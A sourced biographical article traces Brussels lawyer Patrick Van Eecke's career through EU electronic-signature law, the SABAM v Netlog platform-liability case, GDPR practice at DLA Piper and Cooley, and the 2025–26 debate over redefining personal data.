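# Patrick Van Eecke: a Brussels technology lawyer's career from electronic signatures to the EU AI Act

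## Legal training in Leuven and the first European rules on electronic signatures, 1992–2003

Patrick Van Eecke is a Belgian lawyer who advises companies on European technology law from the Brussels office of the law firm Cooley and teaches the subject at the University of Antwerp. Companies and reporters now ask him about the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, largely because he has worked for three decades on the EU technology laws that preceded it. Cooley says he has more than 30 years of experience in the field and that the press often seeks his comments on internet law. These are his own firm's claims, but an article he published in 1995 supports the one about the length of his career.

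The EU legislates on technology mainly through Directives and Regulations. A Directive sets a result that each member state must reach through its own national law by a deadline, so the rules can still differ from country to country. A Regulation applies directly in every member state. *Directive 1999/93/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (1999), which covered electronic signatures, took effect on 19 January 2000, and member states had until July 2001 to pass their own laws, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 1999/93*. A Regulation later replaced it.

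The Court of Justice in Luxembourg is the final authority on what EU law means. A national judge whose case depends on EU law can pause the proceedings and ask the Court to interpret it. The judge then applies that interpretation to the facts. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws and monitors how member states apply them, can publish its own interpretation of a law, but its guidance does not bind the courts.

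### Leuven, Trier and Landwell

Van Eecke earned his law degree from KU Leuven in 1992 and a master of laws from the University of Trier in Germany in 1993. He was a research fellow at Stanford's law faculty in 2001 and received his doctorate in law from KU Leuven in 2003. These dates come from Cooley's biography of him, which also lists a 2013 Harvard Business School course on leadership in professional services firms.

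Van Eecke's academic base was the Interdisciplinary Centre for Law and IT, a research group at KU Leuven under the law professor Jos Dumortier. According to the law firm Timelex, it is now the Centre for IT & IP Law. NetLaw's *Interdisciplinary Centre for Law and ICT* lists its research areas as the internet, information security, personal data, IT contracts and telecommunications. Van Eecke later practised in many of these areas.

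It is unclear how Van Eecke's years at Leuven fit with his first years in private practice. The IT trade publication Computable reported that he worked with Dumortier's centre for eleven years and joined the law firm DLA Piper in 2003. If the eleven years ended in 2003, they would cover the whole period since his first degree, including his year at Trier. But according to The Global Legal Post's *Cooley hires cybersecurity team from DLA Piper in Brussels*, he came to DLA Piper from Landwell, the Belgian law firm associated with the accountants PwC, where he had already held leadership roles. The two posts probably overlapped, but neither outlet says when he started at Landwell, so the available sources do not show for how long. He certainly kept up his connection with Leuven. In 2003 he and Dumortier edited *Elektronische handel*, a commentary on Belgium's new e-commerce laws, for the centre's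 book series, though he could have done this without being employed there.

### How a digital signature works

In 1995 Van Eecke published *Gewestplannen digitaal handtekenen*, a one-page article on signing regional zoning plans digitally. Around the middle of 1997 he wrote *The Legal Aspects of Digital Signatures*, a chapter for the book *Cyberidentities* that explained the technology at length.

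"Electronic signature" is the broad term. It covers everything from a scanned image of someone's handwriting to elaborate cryptography. A digital signature is the cryptographic kind. Each user has a pair of keys, which are simply two related numbers, and a message encrypted with one key opens only with the other. The user keeps the private key secret and lets anyone have the public key. Signing then goes as follows:

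1. The signer settles exactly which file to sign.
2. Software puts the file through a hash function, a calculation that reduces a text of any length to a short code, the hash value. If anyone alters a single character of the file, the hash value changes.
3. The software encrypts the hash value with the signer's private key. The result is the digital signature, which travels with the file. The file itself can stay readable.
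4. The recipient's software calculates the hash value of the file afresh, decrypts the signature with the signer's public key, and compares the two values.

If *m* is the file and *H* the hash function, the signature is *s* = Encrypt(private key, *H*(*m*)). The recipient of a file *m′* checks whether Decrypt(public key, *s*) = *H*(*m′*). If the two sides match, the file has not changed since it was signed, and the signer had the private key.

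The calculation does not establish who that was. An impostor can create a pair of keys and publish the public one under somebody else's name. To guard against this, a third party called a certification authority issues a certificate, a small file confirming that a given public key belongs to a given person, and signs it with its own key. A certificate's reliability depends on the checks behind it, which varied a great deal in 1997. Van Eecke noted that some authorities only tested an e-mail address, while others sent the applicant to a notary. If someone steals the private key, the authority can put the certificate on a public list of revoked certificates, but until then the thief's signatures look genuine. Dekeyser (2006), in *Authenticity in Bits and Bytes*, considered "digital seal" the more accurate name because neither key contains any trace of its owner.

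Electronic signatures posed a legal difficulty because courts had built their rules of evidence around handwritten ones. Dekeyser explains that under the Belgian Civil Code, a party had to prove a contract above a certain value with a signed original, which witnesses could not contradict. Judges expected a signature written by hand directly on the paper, and rejected stamps and carbon copies. A company could therefore show mathematically that an electronic contract was unaltered and still lack the proof the law required.

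### The case for a European law

According to *Digital Signatures* (1997), a notice on the cypherpunks mailing list, the Leuven centre was comparing the digital-signature laws of the member states and their main trading partners in June 1997 to prepare a common European legal instrument. The Interdisciplinary Centre for Law and Information Technology (1999) later published its country-by-country survey for the European Commission as a 466-page book. Van Eecke's chapter briefly covers much of the same material.

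He found two obstacles. Most member states still had old laws that required pen and paper, explicitly or by implication, so the legal value of a digitally signed document was "nonexistent, or at least doubtful". A few governments had begun to change their laws, but each in a different way. The British government proposed compulsory licences for every organisation that offered encryption services, including time-stamping. Germany's new law made licensing optional. France planned to license services that kept messages confidential, but not pure signature services. Under a Danish draft, a foreign certificate would be recognised only if a Danish authority vouched for the foreign authority, whereas German law required proof of equivalent security. A consumer whose signature was valid at home might therefore be unable to use it in another country.

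EU export controls on "dual-use" goods, meaning civilian products with possible military uses, covered cryptography. Van Eecke pointed out that a traveller might have to delete signature software from a laptop before visiting another member state, even though a digital signature does not hide a message's contents from the police.

He proposed a fairly cautious remedy, in which the country where a certification authority was established would supervise it and the other member states would accept that supervision. Common EU requirements would apply only where this failed. He asked for European rules on the authorities' liability, and argued that the law should define signatures in abstract terms because security methods would change. He also saw promise in an EU authority that would certify the national ones, and wanted the Commission to work towards gradually ending the controls on shipments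 between member states.

Van Eecke based this argument on statutes, bills and consultation papers. The chapter gives no count of cross-border deals that had failed, and he observed that new certification businesses were aiming at their home markets. He predicted that national laws would get in the way once people wanted to sign across borders. The Commission had already announced in April 1997 that it would act, so he did not start the campaign.

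### Directive 1999/93 and the technical standards

The Commission proposed a Directive on electronic signatures in May 1998. Van Eecke and Dumortier (1999) discussed the draft in *Electronic signatures*, and Van Eecke wrote another chapter, *Towards a legal acceptance of digital signatures in Europe?* (1999). The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted the Directive on 13 December 1999.

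Article 5 created two levels of legal effect. At the upper level, member states had to treat an electronic signature on electronic data as they treated a handwritten one on paper, and to admit it as evidence. Such a signature had to meet three conditions:

- It was an "advanced" signature: unique to the signatory, able to identify that person, made by means under the signatory's sole control, and linked to the data in such a way that any later change would show.
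- It rested on a "qualified" certificate, whose contents and issuer met detailed requirements in the Directive's annexes.
- The signatory made it with a secure signature-creation device, in practice usually a smart card.

Lawyers soon called this a qualified electronic signature, a term the Directive itself does not use.

The lower level covered all other electronic signatures, including a name typed under an e-mail. Courts could not refuse such a signature solely because it was electronic or because it lacked a qualified certificate or a secure device, but they could still find it unconvincing. A supplier could submit an e-mailed order as evidence, for example, but would still have to persuade the judge that the customer had sent it.

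Even a qualified electronic signature could have different consequences in different countries, because national law still decided which contracts needed a signature and what a handwritten signature proved. The Directive did more to harmonise the rules for certification providers. Member states could not require them to obtain prior authorisation, and a provider that issued qualified certificates to the public was liable to anyone who reasonably relied on an incorrect one, unless it could prove it had not been negligent.

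Much of this resembles what Van Eecke had asked for in 1997, including the abstract definitions and the liability rule, but that does not show that the drafters took it from him. According to Dekeyser, they dropped an early plan to write digital-signature technology into the law because they feared the text would become outdated along with the technology.

Because the law was technology-neutral, it did not specify for engineers exactly what made a device "secure". European industry and the standards bodies set up the European Electronic Signature Standardization Initiative (EESSI) to work this out. Van Eecke represented the Leuven centre on its five-member expert team, alongside people from technology companies, a security consultancy and a university. The *Final Report of the EESSI Expert Team* (Nilsson, Van Eecke and colleagues, 1999), dated 20 July 1999, recommended existing international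 standards wherever these were adequate. For example, certification providers could follow the British security-management code BS 7799, and manufacturers could have signing devices tested against the American standard FIPS 140-1 or the international Common Criteria. The team also called for new specifications, including a common format for qualified certificates and one for signatures that people could still verify long after signing.

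None of this was to be compulsory, but the team proposed starting with one technology, public-key cryptography with certificates and hardware such as smart cards, because the market needed something soon that would clearly satisfy the Directive. Alternatives could follow later. This was a sensible compromise at the time, and it came up again four years later.

### The 2003 study for the Commission

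The Commission had to review the Directive by July 2003 (CORDIS, *A legal framework for electronic signatures*). It commissioned a study from Dumortier, Stefan Kelm, Hans Nilsson, Georgia Skouma and Van Eecke, which the Leuven centre published as *The Legal and Market Aspects of Electronic Signatures* (2003). In October, Dumortier announced that the final report was online, in a message that Kelm forwarded (*Electronic Signatures*, 2003).

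The five authors compared national laws with the Directive provision by provision. They covered the 15 countries then in the EU, the other countries of the European Economic Area, Switzerland, and the states preparing to join the EU. They also looked at how many providers issued qualified certificates, which devices had passed assessment, and what people used signatures for.

Most countries had copied the Directive more or less faithfully, and no member state required foreign providers to obtain prior authorisation. Some supervision schemes, however, came very close to the authorisation that the Directive forbade. Accreditation was supposed to be voluntary, but many governments accepted only accredited providers for their own online services, which left providers little choice. Secure devices were slow and expensive to assess, and more than two products had completed the assessment only in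 Austria, Germany and the Czech Republic.

The market findings were bleaker. Many countries had one provider of qualified certificates or none, and the study found "no natural market demand". Where many people held these certificates, a government had nearly always promoted them. Electronic signatures were used most in online banking, where banks and their customers had agreed their own terms and so hardly needed the Directive. Some businesses paid for qualified signatures because they wrongly believed no other kind was legal.

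The study nevertheless advised against amending the Directive. It mainly blamed weak demand for public-key technology, then the way governments had interpreted the text, and recommended that the Commission issue guidance and act against the worst deviations. It also criticised the standards for arriving late, as the Commission published official references only in July 2003. The only available set for qualified signatures was built around public-key cryptography, which might exclude other technologies. Nilsson and Van Eecke had both served on the EESSI team that proposed starting with that technology, so they were partly reviewing the results of their own advice. This makes the criticism more credible, but the recommendation to leave the law alone is perhaps a little less credible because the Leuven centre had worked for so long towards a European law.

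The European Commission drew partly on the study in its *Report on the operation of Directive 1999/93/EC* (2006) and agreed that the Directive needed no revision for the time being. It conceded that people used qualified signatures much less than expected. Its main explanation was that a bank had little economic reason to give customers a signature they could also use with other companies.

The study had also criticised the Directive for regulating certificates in detail while ignoring related services such as electronic archiving and registered mail. The EU covered trust services more broadly in a 2014 Regulation, which Dumortier describes in *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014 on electronic identification and trust services*. DLA Piper had won the contract for a feasibility study that preceded the Regulation, according to *Rethinking the e-Signatures Directive*. The Directive lapsed in mid-2016.

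### The 2004 book

Van Eecke's long work in Dutch on the subject appears in the literature under two titles, both dated 2004. Dekeyser cites *De handtekening in het recht* ("The signature in law"), from the Brussels publisher Larcier, and relies on it for history. Roman and medieval law gave more weight to seals than to handwritten marks. The handwritten signature, which judges were defending against computers, replaced the seal in western continental Europe only from about the sixteenth century.

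In *Afschaffen van handtekeningen met een beslissingsmodel als leidraad*, Boudrez and Defrenne cite a work whose title translates as "Towards a legal status for the electronic signature" for the point that Belgian law had never formally defined a signature. They also cite it for four functions of a signature: it identifies the signatory, shows agreement with the contents, protects the text against unnoticed changes, and makes people pause before they commit themselves. They were working on a project to abolish needless signatures in Antwerp's city administration, and used these functions to help decide which documents required one.

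It is unclear whether either title is the published doctorate. Boudrez and Defrenne name no publisher for the work they cite, which would suit a thesis, and the Larcier volume could be its commercial edition. But Cooley dates the doctorate to 2003 without giving its title, and neither Dekeyser nor Boudrez and Defrenne call the work they cite a thesis.

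## Teaching in Antwerp, studies for the Commission and the Netlog case, 2003–2012

Van Eecke joined the international law firm DLA Piper in 2003, the year the Leuven team finished its study of electronic signatures. He stayed for more than seventeen years and eventually co-chaired the firm's data-protection practice. According to Computable, he has been a professor at the University of Antwerp since 2004. The university's repository lists a chapter on electronic contracts, Van Eecke and Verbrugge's *De elektronische overeenkomst* (2011), among its law faculty's publications, but does not confirm the starting date.

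According to Cooley's biography, he teaches European information and communications law there and sits on the boards or editorial committees of four law journals, including the Dutch *Computerrecht* and the British *Computer Law & Security Review*. *Patrick Van Eecke*, an undated biography on the course-listing website Coursalytics, also lists teaching at Queen Mary and King's College in London.

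### Studies for the Commission

SMART 2010/008, a feasibility study on a common policy for electronic identification, authentication and signatures, preceded the EU's 2014 Regulation on trust services. DLA Piper's Brussels office carried out the study with four subcontractors: PwC, the consultancy SEALED, an Italian notary's office and the law firm Timelex.

The study supported the Commission's review of the 1999 Directive, which had not defined the legal value of related services such as company seals and time stamps. In June 2012 the Commission proposed a Regulation covering both electronic identification and these wider "trust services" (European Commission, *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment*, 2012). The study was meant to explore this kind of law, but it is unclear how closely the proposal followed its advice or how much of the work Van Eecke did himself.

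According to Cooley's biography, he led two other studies for the Commission. In one, 30 lawyers examined how cloud computing fitted the laws of the 28 member states and whether those laws needed to change. The EU did not have 28 members until July 2013, so this study probably came slightly later than the Netlog case. In the other, 35 lawyers in the EU, the United States and Japan studied technology transfer and how better rules could help research and development in Europe. The biography gives no titles, dates or findings for either study, so the team sizes and his role as leader are his firm's claims. It also says he advised UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, on a model law for using electronic signatures across borders.

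### When a platform is liable for its users

Van Eecke's best-documented work from these years concerns the E-Commerce Directive of 2000. Belgium turned it into national law in March 2003, and his and Dumortier's commentary covers the legislation.

The Directive is meant to strike a compromise on the liability of hosting providers, the services that store information supplied by their users. If a social network were liable as soon as someone uploaded a pirated song, it would have to inspect everything its users posted or leave the business. If it were never liable, the songwriter would often have nobody to sue, because uploaders can be anonymous or have no money.

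Under Article 14, a hosting provider is not liable for illegal material it does not know about. Once it finds out, it must act quickly to remove the material or block access. The provider can lose its protection against claims for damages even without actual knowledge, if it was aware of facts that made the illegality apparent. The protection does not apply where the user acts under the provider's authority or control, so an employer, for example, cannot rely on it for what its employees store on the company's servers.

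This exemption covers much more than copyright. Frosio (2017), in *Reforming Intermediary Liability in the Platform Economy*, quotes Van Eecke's explanation that the exemption extends to contractual, administrative, civil and criminal liability, and to wrongs such as defamation, trade mark infringement and misleading advertising. A platform that loses the exemption is not automatically liable, because the claimant must still show that it broke the ordinary law of the member state.

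The exemption also does not stop a court from ordering a platform to end an infringement or prevent another, but Article 15 limits these orders. Member states may not impose a general obligation on providers to monitor what they store, or to search actively for signs of illegal activity. They may still require monitoring "in a specific case", and much of the later litigation was about how to distinguish a specific duty from a general one.

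The Court of Justice made the exemption harder to rely on in *Google France* (2010), a case about the advertisements beside Google's search results. It accepted that Google could be a hosting provider, but held that the exemption protects only providers whose role is neutral, in the sense of "technical, automatic and passive". Kulk and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2012) point out in *Filtering for Copyright Enforcement in Europe after the Sabam cases* that the Court took this condition from a passage in the Directive's preamble that strictly concerns other services. Van de Kerkhof explains in *To Host or Not to Host* that, under *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), an online marketplace is no longer neutral if it helps sellers optimise the presentation of their offers.

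Most Belgian legal scholars took a view more favourable to platforms, according to the review article *L'exonération de responsabilité des intermédiaires en ligne* (2012). They would let a platform keep its exemption from liability for storing users' material even if it also did other things, to which the ordinary liability rules would apply. The review repeatedly cites a chapter on providers' liability by Van Eecke and P. Gunst, but it attributes this view to Belgian scholars in general.

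### The 2011 article

Van Eecke argued in *Online service providers and liability* (2011), an article for the *Common Market Law Review*, that judges, particularly in the member states, were gradually cutting back the exemption, and he criticised the trend. Platforms increasingly had to monitor their users to remain protected, even though the same Directive prohibited the authorities from making them do so.

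French case law shows how this could happen. In four decisions described in Wolters Kluwer's *Recent decisions of the Paris Court of Appeal*, the judges appeared to accept that a host told about one infringing file also had to stop other users from posting the same material later. Although this duty covers only works the host already knows about, the host cannot recognise a second copy without checking every new upload, so in practice it has to monitor all its users. According to the commentary, neither the Directive nor the French statute provides a basis for such a duty.

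The article's subtitle is "A plea for a balanced approach". Its abstract describes this as a way to keep the exemption while protecting people whose rights are infringed online, but does not explain how it would work. The Directive already balanced these interests to some extent by combining removal on notice with court orders in specific cases. It is unclear whether Van Eecke wanted the courts to return to that balance or was proposing a new one.

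He also had a client with a direct interest in the argument. He represented Netlog when the Court of Justice heard its case in July 2011. He was therefore not a neutral observer, but that does not make the argument wrong, and the contradiction he described was real.

Copyright holders could answer that platforms are often best placed to stop infringement, as the preamble to the EU's 2001 copyright Directive states. *Liability of online hosting platforms* (2018), a report from the Brussels research centre CERRE, later argued on economic grounds that it may make sense to expect more of platforms when monitoring costs them little and the harm is serious. The report also warned that stricter liability could lead platforms to remove lawful material and make it harder for small competitors to enter the market. Google and Microsoft were among its funders, though CERRE says the authors worked independently.

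### SABAM v Netlog

Netlog ran a social network on which users had public profiles with diaries, photos, video clips and lists of friends. Tens of millions of people used it every day, according to the Court of Justice's judgment in *SABAM v Netlog* (2012). SABAM, the Belgian society that licenses music on behalf of authors, composers and publishers, complained that the profiles gave access to works in its catalogue without its permission or any payment.

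In February 2009 SABAM approached Netlog about a fee. On 2 June it demanded that Netlog undertake to stop making the works available, and three weeks later it took the company to court in Brussels. It asked for an order to stop immediately, with a penalty of €1,000 for each day of delay. Belgian copyright law allowed the judge to issue such an order against an intermediary whose service others used to infringe copyright.

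Netlog replied that the order would amount to a general duty to monitor. It said that to comply, it might have to install a filter with the following features:

- The filter would search most of the information stored on Netlog's servers for music, films and other audiovisual works in which SABAM claimed rights, and Netlog would then block the exchange of those files.
- It would apply to all users, including those whom nobody suspected of anything.
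- It would be preventive, so SABAM would not first have to report a particular file.
- Netlog would bear the whole cost.
- It would run for an unlimited period.

This description of the filter came from Netlog, although commentators usually present it as what SABAM requested. SABAM did not contradict it, and the Brussels court put it almost word for word into its question to the Court of Justice. This probably helped Netlog a good deal, because the Court of Justice then had to consider a very broad order with no exceptions or time limit. The judgment lists Van Eecke as Netlog's only lawyer before the Court of Justice, but does not show whether he also wrote the description for the Brussels court.

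The Brussels court decided on 28 June 2010 to refer the case to the Court of Justice. It asked whether a national judge could order this filter based only on the general power to issue injunctions against intermediaries. The Court was to consider the EU Directives on copyright, electronic commerce, data protection and confidential communications, together with the rights to privacy and free expression in the European Convention on Human Rights. Belgium, Italy, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the Commission also submitted observations.

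Before it answered, the Court decided a very similar case, *Scarlet v SABAM*, on 24 November 2011. SABAM wanted an internet access provider to detect and block music that its customers exchanged through peer-to-peer software, which sends files directly between users' computers. The Court held that EU law did not allow a court to order such a filter. Its Netlog judgment, less than three months later, refers to *Scarlet* at nearly every step.

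Wolters Kluwer's *SABAM v. Netlog (CJEU C 360/10) … as expected!* describes much of the *Netlog* judgment as copied from *Scarlet*. It also notes a technical difference that the Court passed over. An access provider would have to inspect traffic passing through the network, whereas Netlog would only have to scan files on its own servers. Article 15 protects both kinds of provider, however, so the difference did not help SABAM. By February 2012 Netlog's victory was no surprise, but the Court had heard the case on 7 July 2011, more than four months before the *Scarlet* judgment.

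The Court first considered the E-Commerce Directive. Nobody disputed that Netlog was a hosting provider. National judges could order it to end existing infringements and prevent future ones, but only within the limits of Article 15. The filter would have required Netlog to identify the files likely to contain protected works, decide which of them users had made available unlawfully, and block those. Netlog would therefore have had to watch almost all the data of all its users, which the Court held to be general monitoring.

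The Court also weighed two rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights: SABAM's right to intellectual property, which the Charter protects but does not make absolute, and Netlog's freedom to conduct a business. Netlog would have had to pay for a complicated, costly and permanent filter, which would also have had to protect works not yet created. The Court found that this would seriously infringe Netlog's freedom and would not strike a fair balance between the two rights.

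Users' rights were at stake too. The filter would have systematically analysed information from their profiles, which counts as personal data because it can identify them. It might also have blocked lawful material, since recognising a song does not necessarily establish whether the user was allowed to post it. Exceptions to copyright differ between member states, some works are no longer protected, and some authors post their own work free of charge.

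On 16 February 2012 the Court ruled that EU law did not allow an injunction requiring this filter. It did not decide whether Netlog owed SABAM money or what a narrower order might lawfully require. The case went back to the judge in Brussels.

Cooley says that Van Eecke successfully represented a social networking platform in a dispute over the Directive's liability exceptions, clearly referring to the Netlog case. He did win on the question referred, but the main issue was the ban on general monitoring, because everyone accepted that Netlog was a hosting provider. The judgment therefore offers little guidance on platforms that select or promote what their users post.

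### How much users gained

Kulk and Zuiderveen Borgesius considered both SABAM judgments reasonable, but concluded that "little is won for privacy and freedom of information". They thought the Court had paid too much attention to the companies' freedom to do business and too little to users. In *Scarlet*, the Court gave data protection and freedom of information one paragraph each. It never explained why data-protection law prohibited the filter, though that law permits some processing without consent. They also warned that the cost argument would weaken as filters became cheaper.

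A cheap filter that checked everyone's files would still breach Article 15, which does not mention cost, so their warning does not undermine the result in Netlog's case. But Article 15 is ordinary legislation, and the EU can change it or make exceptions. The Charter also binds the EU when it legislates. If the Court had relied more on users' rights, the judgment would have been harder to get round with later laws.

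The two scholars pointed out other gaps. A judge could still order a narrower filter, perhaps one that checked only suspected uploaders. A platform could also agree with copyright holders to filter voluntarily. Later policy moved partly in this direction. In 2016 the Commission agreed a voluntary code on illegal hate speech with Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and Microsoft. It also proposed a copyright Directive that Frosio said would introduce filtering obligations for platforms.

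The Digital Services Act, a 2022 Regulation, kept the liability exemptions almost unchanged, as Van de Kerkhof explains, and its Article 8 repeats the ban on general monitoring. It added many duties for platforms, such as providing systems for reporting illegal content.

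## Data-protection practice at DLA Piper and Cooley, 2012–2026

On 25 January 2012, three weeks before the Court of Justice ruled for Netlog, the European Commission proposed replacing the EU's 1995 data-protection Directive with a Regulation. The proposal became the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Much of the work Van Eecke has reported since then, at DLA Piper and later at Cooley, concerns the GDPR.

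### What the GDPR changed for companies

The GDPR covers personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. Many of its basic principles were already in the 1995 Directive, but the GDPR made them much riskier to ignore. Under these principles, a company needs a legal ground for using personal data, such as consent or a contract, should collect no more than it needs, and must keep the data secure.

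Companies now have to prove that they comply with data-protection law. If an authority asks why a shop keeps its customers' addresses for ten years, the shop must be able to show its reasons. Most companies therefore need a register of how they use personal data, contracts with the suppliers that handle it for them, and a written assessment of any high-risk project before it starts.

Under the GDPR, a company that discovers a breach, such as a hack or a lost laptop, has 72 hours to notify the national data-protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. The company often does not know after three days exactly what an intruder took, so it may supply the details in stages.

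The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a group with a turnover of €10 billion, that is €400 million. This maximum applies to breaches of the basic principles, people's rights and the rules on sending data abroad. The maximum for late breach notifications and poor records is half as high.

GDPR compliance became a large business for law firms because almost every employer holds personal data, and all of them had to be ready by 25 May 2018. Much of the proof of compliance consists of policies and contracts, which lawyers draft anyway. The GDPR also uses open-ended terms such as "appropriate" security, so a cautious company will want legal advice on file. New products, suppliers and breaches have created more work since then.

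### Preparing companies and moving data abroad

According to Cooley's biography, Van Eecke has helped more than 200 organisations prepare for the GDPR. Cooley does not name them or say how much of the work his teams did. Most of the work probably dates from his time at DLA Piper, since he left that firm more than two years after the GDPR began to apply.

The biography describes this work as a "gap analysis" followed by "remediation". It also mentions a US software company with branches in five European countries, which he advised on its systems for staff and customer data. For a company like that, a gap analysis would typically go as follows:

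1. The lawyers ask the personnel, sales and IT departments what data they hold, why they hold it, who can see it and where it goes.
2. They compare each use with the GDPR's requirements. They might find, for example, that the Belgian branch sends staff appraisals to the US head office without the necessary safeguards.
3. They list the gaps and rank them by the possible harm to people and the risk of a fine.
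4. The company closes the gaps, starting with the worst. It may need a new contract or policy, or it may have to stop collecting something.

Binding corporate rules address the kind of gap in the second step. The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data out of the European Economic Area so that companies can't escape the law by moving the data. If the Commission has not recognised the destination's laws as adequate, companies often sign standard contract clauses with the recipient. A group with dozens of subsidiaries may have to maintain a great many of these contracts.

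Such a group can instead adopt one set of data-protection rules that binds all its companies and their staff. People whose data it transfers must be able to enforce the rules, and a group company in the EU must accept liability for breaches by members outside the EU. A data-protection authority must approve the rules. They cover only transfers within the group, so transfers to an outside supplier still need a separate arrangement. According to Cooley, Van Eecke guided one multinational through the application, which included checking whether the group followed its own rules. Cooley does not say whether the authority approved them.

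He also drafted a GDPR code of conduct that allowed members of an international association of academic institutions to exchange user credentials across the EU and with countries outside it. For example, when a researcher logs in to a foreign university's database with an account from their home university, the home university has to pass on some information about them. With a common code, the institutions do not have to negotiate the terms of each exchange separately.

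Cooley says Van Eecke has assessed the severity of data breaches, notified authorities and represented several companies accused of infringing the GDPR. It does not give the outcomes. He also advised a large financial company on how to lawfully check customers and payments against sanctions lists.

### The 2018 article on blockchain

*Blockchain and the GDPR: The EU Blockchain Observatory Report* (Van Eecke and Haie, 2018) is a four-page article about a technology that fits the Regulation badly. It appeared in the practitioners' section of the *European Data Protection Law Review*. The Observatory, which follows blockchain projects for the Commission, had published its report on 16 October 2018.

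A blockchain is a shared database that many computers maintain together. *Blockchain and the General Data Protection Regulation* explains that the GDPR assumes all personal data has at least one "controller", a person or organisation against whom people can enforce their rights. Many blockchains conflict with this assumption because they are meant to work without anyone in charge. They also make old entries very hard to change, whereas the GDPR sometimes entitles people to have their data deleted.

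One possible solution is to store only a hash value, the short code that also underlies a digital signature, on the blockchain. But the code may still be linked to a person. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, in *Rethinking GDPR Blockchain and Data Protection by Design*, the Observatory distinguished two risks. The "reversal risk" is that someone recovers the original data, perhaps by hashing every possible phone number until one matches. The "linkability risk" is that patterns in the data reveal who the person is, for instance because the same code keeps appearing. Van Eecke and Haie did not necessarily agree with all of the Observatory's analysis. Whether coded data is still personal data became a much larger political issue in 2025.

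### From DLA Piper to Cooley

By 2020 Van Eecke co-chaired DLA Piper's global data privacy and cybersecurity practice, according to Cooley (2020) and The Global Legal Post. On 1 September that year, Cooley announced that he was joining its Brussels office as a partner.

Three colleagues moved with him: his co-author Anne-Gabrielle Haie, a French lawyer; Enrique Gallego Capdevila, a Spanish lawyer who had also worked at the Commission; and Anrijs Simkus, a Latvian professional support lawyer. Cooley had opened the Brussels office, its first in continental Europe, the year before. The Global Legal Post called the hire "somewhat of a coup" and noted that recent case law had left EU privacy law in flux. It was probably referring to the *Schrems II* judgment of July 2020, in which the Court of Justice struck down the Privacy Shield, an arrangement that thousands of companies used to transfer data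 to the United States. The timing was good for Cooley, which had many American technology clients.

Van Eecke started at Cooley as head of its European cyber, data and privacy practice and vice chair of the global practice. He later became co-chair of the global practice, and Cooley's undated notice *Top 10 Influential Belgian TMT* lists him under that title.

### Clients and rankings

The Legal 500, a directory that ranks law firms, names Van Eecke as head of Cooley's team for EU information-technology regulation. It lists the team's main clients as Grindr, Telesign, SodaStream, eBay, Colt Technology Services, TikTok's owner ByteDance, Docusign, the .eu domain registry EURid, the games company Moon Active and OnlyFans. Its commentary also names Meta and Zoom as clients. Van Eecke may not have advised all of them himself.

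According to the directory, the team represented Grindr before several EU data-protection authorities and advised Docusign on electronic signatures, the subject on which Van Eecke began his career. It also worked for ByteDance on submissions under EU digital rules and on public policy strategy. The team was therefore helping a large platform influence EU regulation as well as comply with it, which is relevant when Van Eecke comments on that regulation.

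The Legal 500 defines leading partners as the strongest in their field, with a leading role in significant matters and wide recognition among competitors and clients. A high ranking is therefore decent evidence of a lawyer's reputation and the kind of work they attract, but it does not measure how often their clients win or whether their clients' compliance programmes work. One client called Van Eecke's knowledge of the field "first class", but firms usually choose which matters and referees to submit, and few would put forward a client likely to be critical.

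Cooley's biography describes Van Eecke as consistently in the top tier for data protection and cyber in two legal directories, Chambers and The Legal 500 Belgium. Cooley's own list of his rankings places him in Chambers' top band for data protection from 2006 to 2025, but only in Tier 2 of The Legal 500's EU table for privacy and data protection from 2021 to 2025. His Tier 1 ranking in The Legal 500 is for information technology. The biography's top-tier claim may refer to a separate Belgian table.

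### The proposed change to the definition of personal data

According to Cooley, *Privacy & Cybersecurity Policy To Watch In 2026* (Grande, 2026), an article for the legal news service Law360, quoted Van Eecke on a plan to refine the GDPR's definition of personal data. Cooley's notice does not include his opinion of the plan.

The Commission published the plan in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws that included a separate proposal to amend the AI Act. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, the stated aim was to make the GDPR easier to follow while keeping its core intact.

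A hospital pseudonymises patient records when it replaces the names with codes and keeps the list that matches them. If it sends the coded records to a research company, they are still personal data for the hospital, which can look up the names. The Commission wanted the law to state that they are not personal data for the company if it has no realistic way of identifying the patients. Inside Privacy's *What to Watch in 2026* describes the change as excluding information that an organisation "cannot reasonably link to an individual".

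The definition matters because the GDPR applies only to personal data. If the records were not personal, the research company would not need a legal ground to use them, and the GDPR would not require it to secure them or report a breach.

According to a Council of the EU document, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), the Commission's text treats identification as unlikely where the law prohibits it or where it would take disproportionate time, cost and labour. The first test is more doubtful, since a legal ban does not stop a thief from identifying people in stolen records.

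Privacy World's *Towards a contextual concept of personal data under the GDPR* (2026) explains that the Commission relied on the Court of Justice's judgment in *EDPS v SRB* (2025). In that case, the EU agency for failing banks had collected comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors and passed them to the consultancy Deloitte with codes instead of names. The Court held that such data is not automatically personal for every recipient, but that the agency, which could still identify the commenters, had to judge its duty to inform them from its own position, not Deloitte's.

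Business groups welcomed the proposal because it would make it easier to keep data anonymous, as Newman (2026) reported in *EU's draft digital rules on personal data create uncertainty, lawmaker says*. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership's *Simplification that Delivers* (2026) argues that an overly broad definition makes companies spend limited compliance budgets on data that poses little risk. That argument is reasonable for the research company if it really cannot identify anyone.

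The EU's two data-protection bodies opposed the change in February 2026: the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions. The EDPB and EDPS (2026) welcomed much of the package but urged lawmakers to leave the definition alone, arguing that the new wording went beyond the Court's case law and would significantly weaken protection. Privacy Laws & Business' *EDPB and EDPS on EU Digital Omnibus* reports that they also objected to letting the Commission decide by implementing act when pseudonymised data stops being personal, because the Commission could then alter the scope of the law.

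The judgment supports the Commission's basic idea that the same data can be personal for one organisation and not for another. It does not resolve the objection about the Commission's new power, since nobody needs that power to follow the Court's ruling.

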